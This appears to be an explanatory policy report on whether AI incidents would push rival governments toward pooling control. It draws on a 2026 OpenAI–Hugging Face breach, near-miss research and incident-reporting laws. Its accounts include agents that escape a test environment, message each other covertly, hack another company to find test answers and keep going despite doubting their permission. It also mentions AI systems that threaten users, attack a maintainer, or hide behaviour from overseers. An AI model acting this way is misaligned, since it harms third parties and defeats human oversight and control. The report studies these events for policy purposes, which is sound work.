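Treaties are slow by comparison. States adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but those covered only notification and assistance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature in July 1968. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an international inspectorate, took 51 months after opening in January 1993. Neither figure includes the years of negotiation beforehand.

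The table shows the chance, under each of the three forecasts, that the AI in question has not yet arrived when an agreement takes effect. The calculations assume the same chance of arrival every month and use exactly 50% for Kokotajlo.

| Time the agreement takes | Christiano | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 84% | 87% | 96% |
| 20 months | 51% | 57% | 84% |
| 51 months | 18% | 24% | 63% |

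The forecasts do not describe quite the same event, and very capable AI could arrive without anyone losing control of it. Still, if an agreement takes more than four years, whether it is likely to come in time depends on whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Their disagreement hardly matters if it takes five months. Patel found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than expected, including the need for a serious plan under either forecast.

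Governments can also stop an activity before they finish a treaty about it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted almost three years until the Soviet Union resumed testing. A pause in frontier training could similarly give governments time to set up a joint authority. But test explosions were fairly easy to detect, whereas a state could continue training in secret or with stolen methods. Kokotajlo's plan, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is therefore a US–China deal with verification.

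### Losing control without a disaster

People could also lose control of an AI without any attack. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning system for this, borrowed from intelligence work. In an Institute for Security and Technology interview about the paper, Tkeshelashvili describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, and then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She says some of this behaviour already occurs in commercial products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch.

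Their scale has five levels of severity. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people could still reverse the situation. At level 3 several warning signs may appear together, but operators can correct course. At level 4 they may start to lose that ability, and the system may be concealing its behaviour and working against its safeguards. If the concealment succeeded, a level 4 system would look like a lower-level one. The scale will be most useful if officials act at level 3, when they are likely to have little harm to cite.

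Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason why officials might not act on a warning. In *The Lemoine Effect*, named after a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient, they argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early. Others correctly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it as the technology improves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the warning signs to become gradually more serious, with no single event that clearly calls for action.

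People could give up control willingly. In November 2026 commentators were arguing about "Handoverism", and Mowshowitz framed the issue as how anyone who builds very powerful AI could avoid handing power over to it. A company that lets AI run its research, or a ministry that lets AI draft and check its decisions, may find after some years that nobody on the staff can do the work or judge the results. Each step could save money and harm no one. The point of no return might then pass unnoticed and without any deaths.

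A slow loss of control would at least give auditors time to measure how much people still understand and can still reverse, and several chances to restore human control. But their checks would have to run on a schedule, because no disaster would prompt them.

### Which catastrophes does the threshold argument cover?

| Catastrophe | What decides when it happens | Would it come too late? |
|---|---|---|
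| Attack by a capable AI that hid its aims | The AI's correct judgement that it can win | Almost certainly |
| Attack by an overconfident AI | The AI's mistaken judgement | Probably not, unless better systems are close behind |
| Mass killing by people using AI | The attackers | Not because of lost control |
| Accident with no hostile aim | Chance, or careless use | Usually not |
| Gradual loss of control | Many small decisions | Quite possibly, and without a visible disaster |

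Only the top row fits the threshold argument completely. This affects the previous section's worked example, which set T, the chance that there is still time to act, at 0.1 after a loss-of-control disaster that kills a million people. That value is reasonable if most such disasters come from systems that waited. If instead half come from overconfident systems, with a T of 0.75, and half from systems that waited, with a T of 0.05, the average T rises to 0.4, and the chance of timely pooling after loss of control rises from about 4% to 17%.

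Some of that gain disappears if people find clumsy attacks reassuring. If governments' willingness to pool is 0.3 after an overconfident system's attack and 0.9 after a patient one's, the average is still 0.6, but the chance of timely pooling falls to about 9%. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases with overconfident systems, so it depends far more on how governments interpret a failed attack than on how much a successful one would frighten them.

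## Are moderate AI incidents dismissed as ordinary accidents?

An AI incident that does little damage can persuade people either that the technology is dangerous or that its safeguards work. Incidents that reassure governments are unlikely to make them give up control of frontier AI. Much of the research on how people react to narrow escapes from hurricanes, bomb plots and spacecraft failures supports the dilemma's second premise, that moderate incidents do not drive rival governments as far as pooling. But some events that killed nobody have changed national policy within a year or two.

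### Why narrow escapes reassure people

A near miss is an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Managers who had near misses received about the same ratings as successful ones, and both groups' ratings differed significantly from those of managers who had failed.

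In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. By the same logic, a government could accept a scientific report on the dangers of AI and still act as if the danger had receded.

Experts make the same mistake. In a study published in 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin compared ordinary people with specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that people in both groups who had narrowly escaped flood damage chose less flood insurance, and some chose none. People who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

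How people respond to a near miss depends on its details. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who heard about a harmless near miss with a hurricane were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing about earlier storms. The effect disappeared when the account included vivid signs of harm. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people conclude that their defences held and "vulnerable" if they conclude that a disaster almost happened.

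But even a vulnerable near miss mostly just removes the false comfort. In this research, people who heard about one were about as cautious as people who had heard of no near miss. If governments react to AI the same way, a frightening incident might leave them no more cautious than before.

It is sometimes reasonable to feel reassured by safety lapses that do no harm. If someone doesn't know how often lapses end in accidents and starts by treating every rate as equally likely, their estimate of the chance that the next lapse will end in an accident falls from 50% to about 8% after ten harmless lapses, and to about 1% after a hundred. If they already knew the rate was one in 20, another harmless lapse would give them no reason to revise it. Nobody knows the rate for AI, and it probably changes as systems become more capable, so a hundred harmless escapes by weak systems are poor evidence about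 the next system.

These experiments mostly concern individuals making choices about familiar hazards. A government also has scientific advisers, lobbyists and voters to consider, any of whom might push it in the other direction.

### How misbehaviour becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but they studied it and judged it acceptable. Flights continued, and each safe return made the next case of damage look normal.

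Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She thought that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision had looked reasonable given the one before. She did not think they had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

Something similar may be happening at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee said OpenAI tries to patch each escape route but cannot patch everything a creative AI might do. One employee's account does not establish how OpenAI's managers see the problem. But patching makes normalisation easier, because each repair lets people treat the incident as closed, even if the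 next model is just as likely to try to escape.

Early AI misbehaviour can also look funny. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened its users. It could not carry out the threats, and people turned them into memes and songs. The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that early attempts at deception or manipulation will nearly always look incompetent, since a competent attempt would do real damage. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they are confident that the child will grow into a normal adult, but nobody has grounds for the same confidence about AI.

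Gwern also objects to the phrase "warning shot" because it describes a conclusion people draw from an event. Promising to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore circular. Unless people say in advance what would count, they can dismiss each incident as a minor bug. Gwern compares this to the Cold War's many nuclear near misses, which convince some people that the danger was real and others that it was never serious.

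This is a good argument against vague promises, but it does not rule out a convincing warning. An incompetent AI with access to a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and the public would take those deaths seriously.

Some sceptics have said in advance what would change their minds. Those in the 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues expected the discovery of an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Equally strong evidence would take a person who started at 10% to about 53%. The sceptics were prepared to learn from the evidence, but they started from so low an estimate that even a large update would leave them fairly calm. They gave these answers when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and they were predicting their reaction to something that had not happened.

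### Getting used to more harm

People can also get used to harm that does occur, if it increases slowly enough. Police forces dropped tear gas from drones in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to attacking robots with no human troops present, and the press has covered such assaults mainly as defence-industry news. People may get used to worsening cyberattacks in the same way, since they will compare each one with the last rather than with the level of harm they accepted ten years ago.

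Concern also fades between events. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combines a field study with two laboratory experiments. After a failed terrorist attack, people's sense of risk rose and then declined, as it does after successful attacks. They also came to think the plot had been further from succeeding than they first believed. An AI incident might therefore create only a brief opportunity for new policy, and by the time diplomats had drafted an agreement, their governments might remember the incident as less serious than it was.

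Surviving a real disaster can have a similar effect. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings after California's Loma Prieta earthquake. Residents whose homes had suffered little damage in the main earthquake tended to assume that aftershocks would do little damage too.

However, a false alarm does not always make people complacent. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions. People who judge each threat separately can forgive a false alarm, which is encouraging for AI campaigners who fear that one would lead people to ignore later warnings.

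### When a harmless event changes policy

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on its signal value, meaning how much people see it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because the public understands trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, can have enormous consequences if it leads people to expect catastrophes. One of his examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody.

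The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1 in October 1957 had an even larger effect, though it harmed no one. Many Americans had been vaguely aware of earlier Soviet advances, including a long-range missile test that August, but had not taken them very seriously. Within a year, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But the United States responded by speeding up, so a strong signal does not guarantee restraint.

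On Slovic's account, AI incidents should have high signal value, because even the developers do not fully understand their models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, saw the July breach as such a signal. He asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain one this capable. But more than a billion people use AI, mostly for ordinary tasks. They may think of it as a familiar product that sometimes goes wrong, and treat an escaped model like a faulty phone.

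The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied which disasters change policy, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He concluded that a shocking event matters most when organised groups are ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had long campaigned for earthquake preparedness, while hurricane preparedness had fewer such advocates. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, nobody was killed, but Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. Lawmakers had been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a decade and could draw on them.

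Birkland's findings help explain why Nohrstedt and colleagues found almost no link between the severity of natural disasters and policy improvements. If policy change depends on preparation and on what people think an event reveals, the number of deaths will be a poor predictor of it. That weakens premise 2, since a moderate AI incident could in principle have a large effect. But the Oil Pollution Act and the spending that followed Sputnik were national measures, and neither required a government to hand power to its rivals.

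### Eight conditions for a successful warning

The eight conditions for a successful warning listed earlier come from a 2026 online essay. The essay applies seven of them to several possible warnings. It leaves out the remaining condition, whether a workable policy is ready, because that depends little on the kind of event.

| Possible warning | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic made with AI | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | AI's role may be impossible to prove, and medicine would want more AI |
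| AI in military command | Already in use | Secret, gradual and useful to armed forces |
| Armed robots used against people | Shocking footage | People adjust to each step, and may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Far better drone software | Could alarm security officials | Likely to attract more military investment |
| Cyberattack on vital services | Likely and visceral, with AI's role fairly easy to detect | Long expected, and defenders would want more AI |

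It is especially difficult to attribute a pandemic to AI. If a terrorist used a commercial AI service to design a pathogen, the company might find the conversations in its records, but it might have deleted them or prefer to hide them. The terrorist could also have divided the work among several accounts and models, or avoided monitored services.

Military use of AI fails to raise alarm for different reasons. About 80,000 American personnel use Maven, a system that helps the armed forces choose targets. Image-recognition models made targeting about ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Officers who see such gains are more likely to ask for better AI than to fear it. Much of the evidence is secret, so the public has little to react to.

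Cyberattacks are harder to dismiss. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down, and the White House became involved after shortages and panic buying followed. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression outside the security world. Public reaction seems to depend more on disruption to daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. But companies can use a cyberattack to sell AI as the defence, and if a hostile state was responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that state.

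The essay concludes that there may be no warning that leads to an adequate response. Requiring many conditions tends to produce that conclusion. If each of the eight had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since a sudden event is more likely to be visceral. Some are also unnecessary. The 1989 Exxon Valdez spill changed the law even though oil spills were not new.

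Hostility to further AI development seems harder to do without. It is doubtful that any event in the table would create it, usually because the incident gives someone a reason to want more AI. The essay does not assess an AI that escapes on its own, which may be the case most likely to create such hostility. An escape directly implicates the developer, and a company cannot easily present a more capable version of the escaped model as the solution.

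### Who tells the story first

Whether an AI incident looks like a resilient or a vulnerable near miss often depends on facts that only the developer has. An escape that an alarm stops after ten minutes suggests that the safeguards work, while one that lasts a weekend and ends only because an outsider notices makes them look much worse. After the July breach, Booth reported that the public still did not know how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. Several experts said this made the breach's severity hard to judge.

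A developer has an interest in promoting the more reassuring account of an incident. It also has the first chance to describe what happened, and may decide whether to disclose it at all. Reporting laws could require disclosure, but the two main American state laws still leave that decision to the company for many near misses.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law covers four kinds of incident with different requirements. The definition is therefore not a single threshold for reporting incidents, though people often describe it that way. In the table below,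 weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Incident | Harm needed before a developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm resulting from that risk |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk |

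A single injury can therefore be enough in two of the four cases. The deception rule requires no injury, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

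Under these rules, if a thief copied the weights of the most dangerous model in the world, or a model escaped its developer's control for a month, the developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. The report might then come too late to prevent the harm, which is the severity dilemma on a small scale.

Booth reported that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. The breach injured nobody, so only the deception rule could have applied. A regulator could argue that the models had subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that the models had exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone and were taking a hacking test at the time.

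New York's RAISE Act also requires large AI companies to disclose serious safety incidents. Booth describes both states' laws as applying only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is looser than SB 53's wording. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for the weaker version the governor signed. If he is right, New York lawmakers had been willing to treat a harmless escape as a warning, but companies persuaded the state not to.

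### Could better rules catch the warnings?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, or a developer losing control? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has suffered harm.
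4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that governments can share information or offer support, or discards it.

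The third criterion follows a public health rule. The World Health Organization's regulations require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die. The criterion would probably have led to immediate escalation of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had lost control of its models.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents from before the breach. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for alerts and three were discarded. The escalated cases included large numbers of sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent, and a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. One alert concerned a coding agent that researched a software maintainer and publicly attacked him after he rejected its work. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because investigators had not confirmed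 that AI played any part.

The Grok case shows why the fourth criterion matters. At the peak, users made about 6,700 images an hour. An assessor who rated each image separately would give it a severity of 2 or 3. The harm qualified for escalation only when the assessor considered the images together. By contrast, SB 53 does not provide for adding incidents together. A company could have a thousand small failures with the same cause and never reach the threshold, so the failures would not trigger a regulatory ratchet.

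The ten incidents tested are too few to show how often the framework would miss a serious warning or raise a false alarm, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Their severity scale also had no way of combining scores across categories. The Grok images and a group of cases in which chatbot use was linked to psychological harm both scored level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any, so escalation depended on the assessors' judgement.

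Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that required escalation whenever such harm occurred would always be triggered, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track losses from fraud and escalate when those losses exceed an agreed limit. Regulators would first have to agree on how to measure each harm, then collect figures from all the main developers, and then set the limits.

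The baseline would determine whether such a system prevented people from getting used to rising harm or made the problem worse. If developers had to report only monthly increases of more than 10%, a harm that grew by 5% a month would never trigger a report, although it would more than triple in two years. If the 10% were measured from the original level instead, the same harm would trigger a report in the second month.

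## What followed the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

The Hugging Face breach is the best real test so far of the claim that moderate incidents do not push rival governments as far as pooling. AI systems acted against their operators' intentions for days, but the harm was limited and no one was injured. Attribution was also unusually easy, because OpenAI admitted within ten days of the break-in that its models were responsible.

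### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack vulnerable software. Some of them escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

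The models were working as agents, copies that each pursue a task with little supervision. The research nonprofit METR found that 1,206 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 took part in the attack, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. Some agents refused to join, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Many of the others already had the right answer to their test question but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked how they had found it.

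According to Booth, Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who the attacker was, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its models to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

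OpenAI's account also described a missed warning. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize how much the agents were communicating, so the tests resumed.

### A warning shot or poor security?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called it a wake-up call about loss of control and security at AI companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for AI legislation, said people should prepare for a world in which even the best containment is not good enough.

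Others saw an ordinary security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of nuclear plant safety systems, told Booth that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often disconnect their critical systems from the internet. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, pointed out that people had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running after the warning signs appeared.

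The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that much of the alarm repeated a story that suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that OpenAI's first announcement was PR first and an apology second. Higgins also reasoned that OpenAI had either permitted the agents to reach Hugging Face or designed the restrictions badly.

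Bad restrictions would explain how the models got out, but not why hundreds of agents kept attacking another company even though some of them had noted that they probably lacked permission. Higgins also wrote that the agents were coordinating as instructed, which OpenAI's account contradicts. The company had trained some agents to work in teams, but the agents in these tests were supposed to work alone.

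Some of OpenAI's own figures support Khlaaf. In later tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. If both findings are right, precautions that OpenAI already used elsewhere would probably have prevented the breach.

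But those findings come from the company with the most to gain from them. As Higgins noted, METR's investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were. A hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring if a company later runs a hundred times as many agents.

How officials explain the breach affects what they do next. A government that blames one company's poor security can deal with that company under its own laws and has no reason to involve Beijing. But if even good security will eventually fail, restraining one country's companies will not be enough.

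### The response before the September summit

In response to the breach, OpenAI paused one stage of training for the newest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It also required closer monitoring of capable models during training and testing. Staff must now stop any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

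Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for a speedy release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about reports of earlier "red flags", as *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts.

Employees of AI labs then issued a statement asking for help in pacing AI development. A company that slows down alone can lose its lead to one that does not, so its staff have good reason to want outside help. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described a surge of public attention to AI risk that month.

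By mid-September, the Trump administration had rejected the AI industry's calls for a slowdown and was stressing the race with China, according to *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese report based on Axios's coverage. China's foreign ministry also rejected the calls and warned against spreading panic. Leaders of American AI companies had been urging the two countries to coordinate on safety standards. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared risks with China.

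At the UN General Assembly in New York later that month, there were also calls for international action on AI. On 24 September, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, including today's systems.

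### The September agreement

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had held preparatory talks in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI safety problems, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that American export controls on advanced chips were not part of the AI talks. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but they are the subject on which the two countries' AI rivalry is sharpest.

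At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late on 25 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the US and China would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

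The announcements gave few details. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology SI, but China's version used "AI" throughout (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The difference would matter if one side thought the channel was only for unusually advanced systems. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

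The July breach shows how such a channel could fail if AI companies in either country are slow to notice what their models are doing or can keep it to themselves. The models entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. For those nine days, the US government could not have learned from OpenAI whose models were responsible, so it could not have told Beijing. Even after that, the government would have depended on OpenAI to come forward, since no law clearly required the company to report the breach.

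### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent.

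Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it, as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By 20 November, he was saying he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

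Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their technological lead. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

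It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. The leaders talked about AI there, but neither Xinhua, in its account of their meeting, nor Bessent, in his remarks afterwards, mentioned a separate session, a list of reportable incidents or an exchange of testing methods. The known results are the military understanding and the undefined guardrails.

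### How far up the ladder did governments go?

The next table places each result on the ladder of responses that runs from a hotline to pooling.

| Result | Place on the ladder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause and new controls | None, since one company acted alone | Any duty on its rivals to do the same |
| US–China dialogue | Below the hotline | Confirmation that it met in November |
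| Incident channel | Hotline | Staff, thresholds and a duty to report, which would make it incident notification |
| Exchange of testing practices | A possible start on shared standards | Evidence that it has happened |
| Human involvement in major military operations | A limit on how states use AI, which the ladder does not cover | Definitions and a way to check |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Shared standards, in name only | Any content |

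No response went as far as inspections or agreed limits on development, and no one in either government publicly proposed a joint authority. The firmest result is the incident channel, which the two governments announced 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure. That was faster than the 1986 nuclear notification convention, but the convention was a binding treaty, and the channel's terms are still unknown.

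### How much of this did the breach cause?

The best evidence that the breach contributed comes from Bessent. He told CNBC after the New York talks that he wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*), he also blamed the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's management rather than on a group of agents, and said the labs were free to slow down whenever they liked.

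Bessent treated the breach as a company's failure, but he also saw runaway agents as something to discuss with China. The breach probably helped put that risk on the agenda, since there had been no public example of comparable size before July. But he did not say the breach was the reason for the channel, and his other concern, non-state groups, had little to do with the breach.

Several other events had a similar effect. Washington was already uneasy in June after an episode involving Anthropic's Fable model. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that members of both parties were asking for more information and that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, was preparing a bill to require tests of frontier models. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes attackers using Anthropic's Claude against a water utility. They had not planned to attack its physical equipment,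 but Claude identified it as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. The employees' statement and the September resignations followed.

The diplomatic calendar also mattered. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May and had planned further meetings, and leaders like to have something to announce at a summit. A communication channel suits that purpose because it sounds important and restricts nobody. Without the breach, the two governments might still have announced an AI dialogue in September. They would have been less likely to include a channel for incidents, though this is a judgement that the public record cannot settle.

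The breach was only one reason for OpenAI's pause. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the incident and, separately, because of what its next model, Astra, would be able to do.

These causes are also hard to separate because the breach may have contributed to some of them. If it helped persuade lab employees to speak out, and their statement helped persuade officials to talk, then the breach was responsible for part of the statement's apparent effect. Interviews with the people involved could establish this, but the order of events cannot, because so much happened between July and September.

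### Did governments discount the breach?

Attorneys general demanded answers about the breach, and a senior American official discussed it while explaining a new channel with China. Concern about AI grew between July and September, although research on near misses suggests that concern fades once the immediate danger has passed. Later events, especially the resignations, seem to have renewed that concern. Trump's language also softened a little, from leaving AI "exactly where it is" in September to wanting some guardrails in November.

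The response was still small compared with the warning. A company that had lost control of its models told the world to expect more such incidents, and the two leading AI powers agreed to set up a way to talk about them. Over the same period, the United States tightened its chip controls and its president promised not to allow strong regulation. Officials seem to have accepted that the risk was real without concluding that their own country should slow down. That fits the threshold model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

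The breach is therefore only weak evidence for premise 2 of the severity dilemma. In this reference's worked example, a contained breach had a 1% chance of making rival governments want to pool control. Suppose someone had thought 1% and 20% were equally plausible. One breach that did not lead to pooling should raise their confidence in 1% only from 50% to about 55%, because pooling was unlikely even at 20%.

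The record is more informative about the lower steps. It counts against the view that people always dismiss incidents without casualties, since rivals created something new within ten weeks of this one. It will be the start of a regulatory ratchet only if they add to it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, and a channel that nobody staffs or tests will not create that habit.

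Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written list of incidents that each side must report would turn the channel from a hotline into an incident notification system.

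## What did nuclear power accidents change?

Nuclear power has a much longer history of accidents than AI, so it is a good test of the regulatory ratchet. Its four best-known accidents span 54 years, and each led to new rules or closures somewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was founded before the first of them.

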